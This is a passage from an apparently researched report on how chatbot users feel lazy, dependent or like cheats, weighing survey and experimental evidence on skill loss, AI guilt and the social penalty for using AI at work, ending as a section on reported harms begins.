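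Nobody knows how many readers felt manipulated when they found out, because Jaidka and Ahmed studied the comments, not the people who read them. The Elon survey would have missed these readers. It asked what people had experienced "when you used LLMs", and it took place while the experiment was still running, when the readers thought they were arguing with other people.

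## Feeling lazy or too dependent

In the January 2025 survey, 50% of users said they had felt lazy or felt they were taking a too-easy shortcut, and 33% said they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers. These feelings are separate from the larger worry that chatbots are making people worse at thinking, though people often group them together. A user's skills can decline or stay the same whether or not the user feels lazy.

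### Effort, offloading, dependence and loss

Sparing effort means doing less work to get a result. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for letting a tool do some of the remembering, calculating or composing in a mental task. Depending on a tool means being unable or unwilling to do the task acceptably without it. Losing a skill means becoming worse at doing the task unaided.

Offloading work to a chatbot usually saves effort, but not always. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using an unfamiliar code package and let half of them use an AI assistant. Some in that half asked it up to 15 questions or spent over 30% of the available time writing queries, and on average the group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster. Someone can also depend completely on a chatbot without losing any skill, as when a person who has never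 learned Portuguese has it write to her landlord in Lisbon.

Hardly anyone would call Nadia lazy for using a calculator to add tax to an order of candles. She may be slower at multiplication than she was at school, but this matters little if she can still spot an absurd total. Relying on a calculator matters more for a child who is just learning fractions. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people can't learn algebra without understanding fractions, even though fractions may seem like a job for a calculator.

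Suppose a chatbot writes Nadia's email turning down a supplier. She could have written it herself in ten minutes, so using the chatbot this once doesn't make her dependent or less skilled. She may still feel lazy, perhaps because she thinks the supplier deserved her own words. If a year later she can't face writing any email without the chatbot, she has become dependent. To find out whether she has also lost skill, someone would have to compare an email she writes unaided with those she wrote before she used the chatbot.

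Nadia's essay for her business class is different because her teacher assigned it only to make her think. If the chatbot writes it, she may not lose any skill she already had, but she doesn't learn what the assignment was meant to teach. Most experiments on chatbots and skill measure this failure to learn, and far fewer measure the loss of existing skills.

The survey item on "being lazy or taking a too-easy shortcut" records only whether people thought they had put in less effort than they should have. People set that standard very differently, so someone who had a chatbot write one thank-you note might say "yes" while a student who delegates every essay says "no". The item on dependence comes closer to measuring ability, but it too records a belief. Elon asked each half of its sample about only one of the two items. If the halves were alike, at least 17% of users, give or take about 10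 points, had felt lazy without feeling too dependent.

### What users report about learning and decline

In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 33% mentioned that AI helps people learn, and 17% mentioned cognitive atrophy, meaning a decline in thinking or skill from relying on AI. Of those who mentioned learning, 91% had experienced the benefit in some way. Of those who mentioned atrophy, 46% had seen it firsthand, which is about 8% of all interviewees. That 8% includes people who had seen the decline in others rather than in themselves.

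Teachers were the most likely to have seen atrophy firsthand, presumably in their students (24%, compared with 19% of academics and 16% of students). More than half of the students had also experienced learning benefits. Tradespeople reported nearly as much learning (45%) but almost no atrophy (4%).

Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people learn by choice. An electrician who wants to understand a circuit has no reason to skip the explanation, while a student with an essay due on Friday can save an evening by letting a chatbot write it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap between tradespeople and students is that a chatbot can write an essay but can't wire a house, so tradespeople have less of their main work to hand over.

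Some interviewees described losing something by relying on AI, while others only feared that they were. A South Korean interviewee had earned excellent grades by memorising AI's answers and felt "self-reproach". An Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

Users gave more favourable answers when Pew Research Center asked whether chatbots help or hurt them. The percentages below are of the 2,605 chatbot users surveyed, so they are higher than the shares of all adults.

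| | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How productive you are | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| How informed you are | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| How creative you are | 43% | 35% | 22% |

These answers are compatible with the reports of decline. People asked how productive they are will count the work they finish with a chatbot's help, so someone could truthfully answer "helps a lot" while getting worse at working alone. Creativity is the closest of the three to a personal ability, and it's also the one where the most users saw harm.

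### What people can do once the AI is gone

Experiments can test whether these reports reflect a real loss. Liu and colleagues ran three, in which some people could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip any problem, so the skip rate is a rough measure of their willingness to try.

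| Task | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with an assistant could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. The analysis lost 49 people, mostly because of this cutoff, and 43 of them were in the group without AI. The larger fractions experiment avoided the problem by testing everyone before the assistant appeared, and it found a gap of 6 points. The difference in skipping was also small enough to be due to chance.

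Even the 6-point difference may not mean that AI damaged anyone's ability. The people without AI had just practised on eleven problems by themselves. Those with AI had often practised very little, since 61% said they used it mainly to get answers. The people who used it this way later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so skipping a fraction problem may have been a reasonable way to finish sooner. The sessions lasted around 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

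Programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment also learned less. They averaged 50% on a quiz about the new code, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI, according to Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?* Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone's screen and found six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people mostly left the writing or debugging to AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and averages ranged from 65% to 86%. These averages are rough because only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, and people who were keener to learn may have chosen the patterns with higher scores.

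In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken afterward without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if AI made no difference.

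The immediate gain is somewhat doubtful because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the test a week later.

What participants had been told may help explain why the two sets of results differ. The Middlebury students knew that tests were coming, could win money for correct answers and had little else to do with any time they saved. Students with and without AI spent about the same time on the task, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Liu's participants had no such reason to learn while the assistant was available.

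How students used AI seemed to matter at Middlebury too. Those who had it do the work for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but their advantage had vanished when they wrote unaided a week later. They made up only 9% of the AI users, or about six people. Stronger evidence comes from six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same tool for explanation or practice. In four, this raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. *Designing Against Deskilling*, an experiment from September 2026, also suggests that how people use AI matters. It found no significant harm from AI access by itself (62% correct unaided, against 65% for people without access), while feedback designed to make people reflect on their own learning led them to leave fewer answers to the AI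 and score higher later.

### Months of homework instead of minutes in a laboratory

Outside a laboratory, people can use AI to finish work early. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, comparing those who started using AI with those who never did. Six months after pupils started, their homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, which suggests they were copying answers. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as non-users in exams.

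The pupils chose when to start using AI, so something else may have caused part of the drop. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a child who turns to AI and falls behind at school after their parents move away for work. It considers this probably a minor factor, but calls the effect, 1.4 standard deviations, extraordinarily large for education research. Part of that size comes from averaging scores over seven to nine subjects, which reduces the spread between pupils. The effect is about half as large when measured against the spread within a single subject.

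*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a similar reversal in a randomised trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school pupils. Some pupils practised maths with a chatbot that would give them the answers. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. Other pupils used an AI tutor that encouraged them to work on the problems themselves. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and they did no worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

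AI can therefore help or hurt learning, and an average over all uses hides this. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that tested people without AI and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, but many of those studies used specially designed tutors. Researchers at Stanford University were more cautious about schools. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* counted only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect among more than 800 papers, and it warns that gains can weaken or disappear when pupils no longer have AI.

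### Early studies that drew wide attention

Much of the public worry about mental decline goes back to smaller studies from 2025. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. According to Strömberg and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT users were worse at recalling their own arguments and showed reduced brain connectivity as they wrote. Liu and colleagues cite the study as an example of evidence from small samples. A less alarming reading is that people's brains were doing less because they had offloaded some of the writing to the chatbot. A recording made during the task can't show whether any harm lasts.

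*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with the same ambiguity. Students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, and those without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. The AI group may not have forgotten the line, since ChatGPT could have written it. But they also did worse on a quiz about the material, so they had missed more than the wording of the code.

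In another 2025 study, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who reported that critical thinking took them less effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin object that such surveys may not capture AI's causal effects. The study also relied on workers' own reports of their effort so, like the Elon survey, it can't show whether they had become worse at thinking.

Early evidence in AI's favour has been no more reliable. A widely shared analysis of 51 studies concluded that ChatGPT improves learning, but the journal retracted it over "discrepancies", according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026).

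### Losing a skill one already had

The clearest measurements of lost skill come from tools other than chatbots. Lenharo describes a study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced software that flags a kind of precancerous growth, but made it available only on some days. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

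The study compared results over time and wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed. But it's a better test of decline than the experiments with students, because these doctors had already mastered the skill. Lenharo also describes accountants who had relied on automated software for over a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost it.

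Worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI is far more common than evidence that it happens. In a 2026 survey of American health workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses had this worry.

### Whether the feeling tracks the loss

A direct test would ask people how lazy or dependent they feel and then measure what they can do without a chatbot. The closest evidence is about how well people judge their own performance, and it is mixed.

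At Middlebury, students with AI access scored higher on the test but rated their knowledge no higher than other students did. When Contractor and Reyes later asked these students how much AI had changed their scores, their average guess was 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9. Students who hadn't been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points. Using AI on a task may therefore make people more realistic about its effect, although the average can be accurate even if many individual guesses were much too high or too low.

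*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people did better in a game when they had AI's help but had no reliable advantage in a later round without it. They still rated their success in that later round higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. Those who had done best with AI tended to do worse without it. If success with a tool makes people overconfident, the users who lose most may be among the least likely to tell a pollster they've become dependent.

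People may also feel lazy or dependent without having lost any skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting answers in seconds, work without AI seems harder than it used to. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how someone could feel dependent on a chatbot for emails while still being able to write them well without it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. Records of what participants did showed that those with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". The term refers to checking one's own thinking less, which a person can do without feeling lazy.

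### The view that saving effort is the point

Many people don't regret relying on chatbots. Tools exist to save effort, and someone who feels guilty about having a chatbot write an email may have learned to value work only when it is hard. In Anthropic's interviews, about 11% of people expressed no concern about AI, and they tended to see it as a neutral tool like electricity or the internet.

This view is convincing about the email, because Nadia wanted to turn down a supplier, did so, and could write the next such email herself. The Middlebury experiment also gives the view some support. Less effort on one part of a task can leave more for another, and students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing, enjoyed the task more and still learned at least as much as those without it.

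It is much less convincing about schoolwork. The Chinese pupils saved 19 minutes per assignment and got better homework marks, but their exam results suggest that they missed much of what the homework was meant to teach them.

If the unease came only from a work ethic, it should also be about as common wherever AI saves effort. In Anthropic's interviews, however, reports of decline were concentrated in education and rare among tradespeople, which fits better with a concern about learning. But those interviewees described atrophy rather than the laziness that Elon's respondents reported, so much of the 50% could still come from a work ethic, or from the expectation that colleagues will think AI users lazy.

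Outside education, losing a skill matters only if someone will need it. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, and most drivers seem to accept this. Losing skills is a bigger problem for programmers because they often have to check the code AI writes. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, those who had used the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

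## Feeling like a cheat and being judged for using AI

People who feel like cheats usually think they broke a rule or misled someone, as well as feeling lazy. In January 2025, 35% of American chatbot users said they had felt like they were cheating, but they may have meant different things by "cheating".

### What people can mean by cheating

The most obvious way to cheat is to break a rule. Nadia's business course bans chatbots, so she cheats when she has one write her sales forecast, even if she later admits it.

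People also call it cheating to pass off someone else's work as your own. Suppose a chatbot writes a birthday poem for Nadia's sister and Nadia signs it. No rule forbids this, but her sister will think Nadia wrote the poem. Whether signing a chatbot's writing misleads anyone depends on what the reader expects. Customers don't expect the owner of a candle business to have written the safety instructions on the label, so a chatbot could write those without deceiving them. If everyone came to assume that chatbots write birthday poems, Nadia's poem wouldn't deceive her sister either.

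People seem less sure how to credit a chatbot than how to credit a person. *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (Aal, Aal and colleagues, 2025) cites research on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people who wrote with AI neither claimed authorship nor credited the AI, but were more willing to acknowledge a human ghostwriter.

People can also feel like cheats when they fall short of their own standard of effort. Nadia might decide to learn bookkeeping by summarising every chapter of a textbook, then have a chatbot write the summaries. Nobody else will read them, so she deceives no one and breaks no rule, but she may still feel like a cheat.

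These three cases need different remedies. Nadia's teacher could lift the ban on chatbots, and Nadia could tell her sister who wrote the poem, but neither would make her feel that she had earned the summaries. A survey item such as "felt like they were cheating" covers all three.

### Feeling like a cheat where no rule forbids AI

Many office workers associate AI with cheating even when they don't mention a ban on it. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, surveyed 17,372 desk workers in 15 countries for *The Fall 2024 Workforce Index Shows Executives and Employees Investing in AI* (2024). It found that 48% would be uncomfortable admitting to their manager that they had used AI for at least one of 11 common tasks, such as writing messages and analysing data.

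Of these uncomfortable workers, 47% said one reason was that using AI felt like cheating. Nearly as many feared seeming less competent (46%) or lazy (46%). The least common reason, given by 21%, was that company policy discouraged or banned AI. So at least 26% of them (47 − 21) cited cheating but not company policy.

The 47% is a share of the uncomfortable workers, or about 23% of all desk workers (0.48 × 0.47). Many of them had probably never used AI at work, since Slack had found in March 2024 that only 32% of desk workers had tried it. They were imagining a conversation with their manager, so their answers reflect what they thought was acceptable more than anything they had done.

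Workers may not know they are allowed to use AI even when it isn't banned. Slack found that 45% had no explicit permission. HRD's *Many workers fear AI dependency more than job loss* quotes a 22-year-old Californian who complained that "the rules keep changing".

*‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of American workers in which 53.4% of top executives said they hid their use of AI, compared with 48.8% of all employees. The difference could easily be chance, because a survey of about 1,000 workers includes few top executives. But fear of breaking company policy is unlikely to explain why so many executives hide their use of AI, since they help write the rules.

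### What surveys of workers have found

Most surveys on AI and cheating at work come from companies that sell something to employers. Employment Hero, which sells payroll and staff management software, surveyed 5,454 workers in four countries in April and May 2026. Employment Hero's *The Australian AI paradox* gives the Australian results, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Nearly half of Canadian workers feel guilty using AI at work* gives the Canadian ones. In the United States, Acceleration Community of Companies, a group of marketing and public relations agencies, published a survey in *ACC Intelligence Research Finds Workers Fear AI Dependency More Than Job Replacement* (2026). WalkMe, whose software guides employees through other programs, published surveys in a press release (2025) and in *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026).

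| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | What they reported | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, August 2024 | Workplace messaging software | 17,372 desk workers in 15 countries | Feeling that AI is cheating, as a reason not to tell a manager | 47 (of the 48% who would be uncomfortable) |
| Employment Hero, Australia, 2026 | Payroll and staffing software | 1,634 workers | Using AI for parts of their job feels like "cheating" | 42 |
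| Canadian HR Reporter, on Employment Hero's survey, 2026 | Payroll and staffing software | 1,500 workers | Using AI for parts of their job feels like cheating | 39 |
| Acceleration Community of Companies, May 2026 | Marketing and public relations | 1,000 full-time US employees | Have felt that using AI is cheating | 30 |
| WalkMe, July 2025 | Software that guides employees through other software | 1,000 US workers who use AI | Have claimed not to use AI, to avoid judgement | 49 |
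| WalkMe, June 2026 | Software that guides employees through other software | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Have passed off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5 |

The gap between the American 30% and the Canadian 39% may not reflect a real difference, because only 76% of the American respondents used AI at all. If the other 24% had never felt that using AI was cheating, the 30% would equal 39% of users (0.30 / 0.76).

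The American figure is also uncertain because SecurityBrief, reporting on what appears to be the same survey, put the share who had felt like cheats at 36%. It also gave higher figures for guilt about a task feeling too easy (28% instead of 23%) and for hiding AI use (22% instead of 17%). Leaving out people who don't use AI would raise all three figures, but not to exactly these values.

Employment Hero's *Workers Think AI Is Cheating And It’s Killing Growth* reports that 42% of workers across the four countries surveyed said AI felt like cheating, and 41% felt guilty using it. In Canada, 43% felt guilty, and among Gen Z, the youngest workers, 56% did. These figures may be somewhat too high because people tend to agree with ready-made statements.

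Estimates of how many people hide their use of AI vary even more. In the American survey, 17% had hidden their AI tools or methods from others, and 10% had lied about using AI to complete work. Employment Hero's figure is 34% in both Australia and Canada. The Australian article describes these people as using AI "without their employer knowing", but the Canadian one reports that they actively hide it, which would exclude workers whose managers never asked.

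The people who feel like cheats can also be different from those who pass off AI work. Employment Hero's *AI guilt at work* reports that 38% of workers in New Zealand agreed that using AI for parts of their job feels like cheating, and 32% admitted presenting AI-generated work as their own. These groups may not overlap at all, since the percentages add up to only 70%, though the article treats the two figures as parts of one pattern. Some people may feel guilty because they are scrupulous, and others may pass off AI work because they see nothing wrong with it.

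### Whether fewer workers now pass off AI work

WalkMe reports that the share of workers who had passed off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. With samples of 1,000 and 2,037, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so a 16-point fall would be substantial if both surveys used the same question.

It's not clear that respondents passed off AI work as their own. The 2025 press release has no figure for this, and the closest match is the 49% who had "claimed not to use AI to avoid judgment". The Gen Z results are ambiguous in the same way. In the release, 62% had hidden their use of AI, while Lichtenberg wrote that 62.6% had used AI for work and pretended it was all their own effort. These look like two descriptions of one result.

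Someone can conceal their use of AI without passing off its work as their own. An accountant might ask a chatbot to explain a tax rule, then write the report herself and tell her colleagues that she never uses AI. She has lied about her methods, but the report is her own. If WalkMe asked about concealment in 2025 and passing off in 2026, the change of question could explain part of the fall.

WalkMe's explanation is that workers "are not becoming more deceptive; they are becoming more comfortable". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, suggests that lying has become unnecessary because workers now believe they are competent with AI. That could explain why fewer people pretend to understand AI in meetings (45.2% in 2025 and 28.3% in 2026). It's less convincing for passing off AI's work as their own, because a worker who is confident with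 AI can still want the credit for what it wrote. Perhaps more workers now assume that everyone uses AI and no longer think that handing in an unlabelled AI report is passing it off as their own.

### How the sponsors' interests affect the results

These companies have little reason to invent numbers, but they choose the questions and interpret the answers. A company that sells AI tools or help with them benefits if guilt about using AI appears common and fixable. Slack's report recommends that employers set up a Slack channel for discussing AI. WalkMe's release emphasises that workers want guidance built into the tools they already use, which is what WalkMe sells. The Australian article ends by advertising Employment Hero's AI-powered system.

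Employment Hero assumes, perhaps rightly, that workers feel guilty because their employers have never openly approved of AI. Michael Batko, who runs a company that sets up AI systems for small businesses, went further, telling Employment Hero that the guilt "isn't really about AI. It's about permission." In *Workers feel using AI is 'cheating', hide AI use from employers* (McNamara, 2026), James Keene, an Employment Hero director, similarly says that staff who hide their AI use are mostly unsure whether their employer encourages it.

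The marketing group, by contrast, gains publicity from a striking result, and it announced "a new kind of AI guilt" in its press release. None of the sponsors would benefit from the explanation that some workers feel guilty because they really are misleading someone.

### Guilt and shame about creative work

Researchers call guilt or shame about having used AI for a task "AI guilt", and they have studied it mainly among students. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, November 2026) extends the question to creative work, most of it unpaid. The participants, 201 American and 250 British adults who all used AI at least twice a week, recalled two things they had made, one alone and one with AI, and rated how they had felt while making each. The table gives their average ratings on seven-point scales.

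| Rating | US, alone | US, with AI | UK, alone | UK, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 1.48 | 2.16 | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Shame | 1.55 | 1.99 | 1.40 | 1.66 |
| Feeling authentic | 6.14 | 4.95 | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Positive feelings | 5.49 | 4.56 | 5.47 | 4.56 |

Guilt and shame were higher with AI in both countries, but they remained near the bottom of the scale, where 1 means "very slightly or not at all". Positive feelings fell by more than guilt and shame rose. In the American study, a broader measure of ten negative emotions barely changed, so people weren't generally unhappier when they used AI.

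The American guilt ratings for work with AI averaged only 1.16 points above the minimum, but their standard deviation was 1.64, so many people must have felt hardly any guilt while a minority felt a moderate amount. This fits with the worker surveys, where 30–42% associated AI with cheating, because those surveys counted people without measuring how strongly they felt.

The studies can't show that AI caused the guilt, because Carson and colleagues didn't assign people to use AI for particular projects. People may have turned to AI for projects they cared less about or had less time for. Among the works British participants recalled, those made alone included more than twice as many crafts and hobby projects as those made with AI. The difference in shame, but not in guilt, was larger when British participants described the work with AI first.

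About 70% of the Americans and 80% of the British were not paid for the work they made with AI. Employers' policies probably didn't apply to most of these works, so the guilt probably had more to do with honesty or the makers' own standards. Carson and colleagues suggest that people may feel they are cheating, deceiving someone or handing over something they ought to enjoy doing. They cite an experiment by Hass and others in which people felt guiltier when AI wrote an emotionally meaningful message, because passing off the AI's words as their own felt dishonest.

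Aal and colleagues describe how their own feelings about AI developed over a year of academic work. One felt guilty about giving AI tasks he used to do himself, which is a worry about effort. Another was uncomfortable using it where people couldn't be open about it, which is closer to a worry about deception. They report that guilt gave way to confidence as they became more skilled and more open. They are a few researchers writing about themselves, so their accounts can't show how common AI guilt is or how long it usually lasts.

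### Whether colleagues really think less of AI users

Workers who fear that colleagues will judge them for using AI are largely right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined completing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary data dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to consider them lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They were also less willing to tell anyone about the tool.

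The second experiment tested whether people do judge AI users this way. Reif and colleagues had 1,215 people read a short description of an employee who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

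An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), offers an explanation. AI lets workers get good results with less effort or ability, so observers can't tell from the result how much credit a worker deserves. Many apparently assume the worker deserves little.

In these experiments, strangers judged people they had only read about. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for someone with a long reputation for hard work. Nadia's customers, for example, might not mind if they had watched her pour candles for ten years.

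In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), paid workers relied less on AI when the manager evaluating them could see how much they used it. Some of these workers later ranked 20 others by how well they expected them to do in a second job. They often ranked a worker above one who was 10 percentage points more accurate but relied more on AI, even though they knew what it was like to be judged for using AI. But they earned money for good predictions, so they may simply have thought that people who relied less on AI were more skilled.

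*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that workers are less inclined to help a colleague who works with AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, cites studies in which evaluators judged novices more harshly than established professionals. In November 2026, *AI-Induced Social Erosion* called negative views of colleagues who use AI "fairly established".

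Researchers disagree about who is judged most harshly for using AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical computer code and changed only what they were told about how an engineer had written it. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they thought AI had helped, and the penalty was greater for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such differences between groups.

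### What "ten times lazier" means

In spring 2026, Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, showed 961 American office workers the same email, supposedly from a colleague, summarising a business proposal. Some saw a note saying that the colleague had used AI, and others saw a note that didn't mention AI. According to Atlassian, the workers rated the colleague who disclosed using AI as "10x lazier" and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that colleague for an important project.

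A tenfold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. A rise from 2% to 20% of evaluators calling someone lazy is tenfold, and so is a rise from 9% to 90%. If Atlassian was comparing such shares, at most 10% of evaluators could have called the colleague lazy when the note didn't mention AI, because ten times any larger share would exceed 100%. The figure may sound dramatic mainly because hardly anyone calls a colleague lazy for writing an ordinary email.

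Evaluators were less likely to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, though many still did. Among those who read that AI had saved the colleague time, 43% recommended the colleague, compared with 51% of those who read that the colleague had used AI to support the team and the client. Given the 24-point gap, roughly 70% must have recommended the colleague whose note didn't mention AI.

Since everyone read the same email, its quality can't explain the lower ratings. A lower rating for effort may still be fair, because someone who uses AI to write an email probably does put in less effort. It's harder to justify calling the colleague less principled, as Atlassian's evaluators also did, because the colleague had been honest about using AI.

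Atlassian also surveyed 1,006 office workers about their own AI use, and nearly 80% said they were entirely open about it with managers and colleagues. Most of them either don't expect to be punished for it or work in places where they won't be.

### Love letters, apologies and wedding vows

People judge others most harshly for using AI to write personal messages. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues, which asked 3,935 British participants about people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants were much less critical of using AI for code or schedules than for personal messages, which made the user seem lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy.

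These impressions persisted even when the user was honest about the AI, gave good reasons for using it and finished the message without its help, so deception can't be the whole problem. Claessens and colleagues argue that effort is a sign of how much someone cares. If Nadia wrongly blames her supplier for the wax and has a chatbot write her apology, the supplier might doubt that she is sorry even if the wording is perfect. Learning that a chatbot wrote it would do little to reassure him.

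Those who write such messages and those who judge them may therefore object to different things. In the experiment by Hass and others, writers felt guilty because they thought they were being dishonest. Nadia could relieve that guilt by telling the supplier she used a chatbot, but he might think less of her for it.

### When the penalty shrinks or disappears

Even within ordinary work, how people judge AI use depends on the task. In the fourth experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,006 people evaluated candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty for using AI disappeared for the digital task, and people thought AI users were slightly better suited to it than candidates who used traditional software.

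How AI users are judged also depends on who is judging them. People who often used AI were less likely to think that AI users were lazy, and Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that the bias disappears among frequent users. In Atlassian's experiment, the tendency to see AI users as lazier almost vanished among evaluators whose companies celebrate the use of AI. Those evaluators also considered AI users more efficient than colleagues who didn't mention AI.

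Atlassian concludes that employers can remove the stigma by changing their culture, but it asked evaluators to describe their own teams rather than assigning them to different cultures. People in teams that celebrate AI probably use it more, and may have chosen their jobs partly because they like technology. The difference between frequent users and others is also hard to interpret, because using AI may make people more tolerant of it, or tolerant people may start using it sooner.

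The evidence about how workers describe their AI use is stronger, because Atlassian did assign the notes. Describing AI as helping the team rather than saving time raised ratings of effort by 11 points (from 45% to 56%) and recommendations by 8 points. This was far from enough to close the gap with colleagues who didn't mention AI.

### The chatbot or the surrounding norms

People feel they are cheating partly because a chatbot can do so much of the work. It can write almost all of a business proposal in seconds, and the reader can't see how much the worker contributed. Workers who use a dashboard aren't suspected of letting it write the proposal, because it can't. In the experiments by Reif and colleagues, people were also more critical of help from AI than of help from a colleague, so they weren't simply objecting to getting help.

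But those abilities can't explain why the same use of AI looks lazy to one evaluator and efficient to another. Workplace norms seem to matter more. Workers associate AI with cheating even when they know of no ban, and they correctly expect many colleagues to disapprove. If the fall in WalkMe's figures is real, it also supports this view, because chatbots became more capable over that year while fewer workers admitted passing off AI work as their own.

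The evidence for norms is still indirect, because most of it concerns how people judge others. A better test would randomly assign some employers to give clear permission to use AI, then compare their workers' guilt with that of workers elsewhere. Batko predicts that guilt "evaporates the moment leadership goes first", but the surveys he and Employment Hero draw on can't show this.

Permission to use AI would probably help less outside work. Nobody had forbidden most of Carson's participants to use AI for their own stories and pictures, yet some still felt guilty. People also expect an apology to take some effort, and an employer's approval of chatbots can't change that.

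Students can have good reason to feel like cheats even when they're allowed to use chatbots. If Nadia's course permitted chatbots and she said one wrote her forecast, she wouldn't be breaking any rules or deceiving anyone, but she still wouldn't know how to make a forecast.

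## Reports of harm

Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, for example in their health, money, relationships or grasp of reality. In January 2025, 17% of American chatbot users said that using LLMs had hurt their emotional or physical health. Chat logs and complaints to regulators describe much more serious cases, including delusions and a suicide, but they can't show how common these cases are.

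### Harm, annoyance, regret and offence

An answer can be unpleasant without doing any harm. Nadia is annoyed when a chatbot ignores her request for short product descriptions three times in a row. She is offended when it suggests a crude slogan for her candles. She regrets letting it name her best-selling candle, because she would have enjoyed choosing the name herself. These experiences may not leave her any worse off a week later. She would be harmed if she burned her hand on hot wax, didn't see a doctor because a chatbot said she didn't need one, and ended up with an infection.

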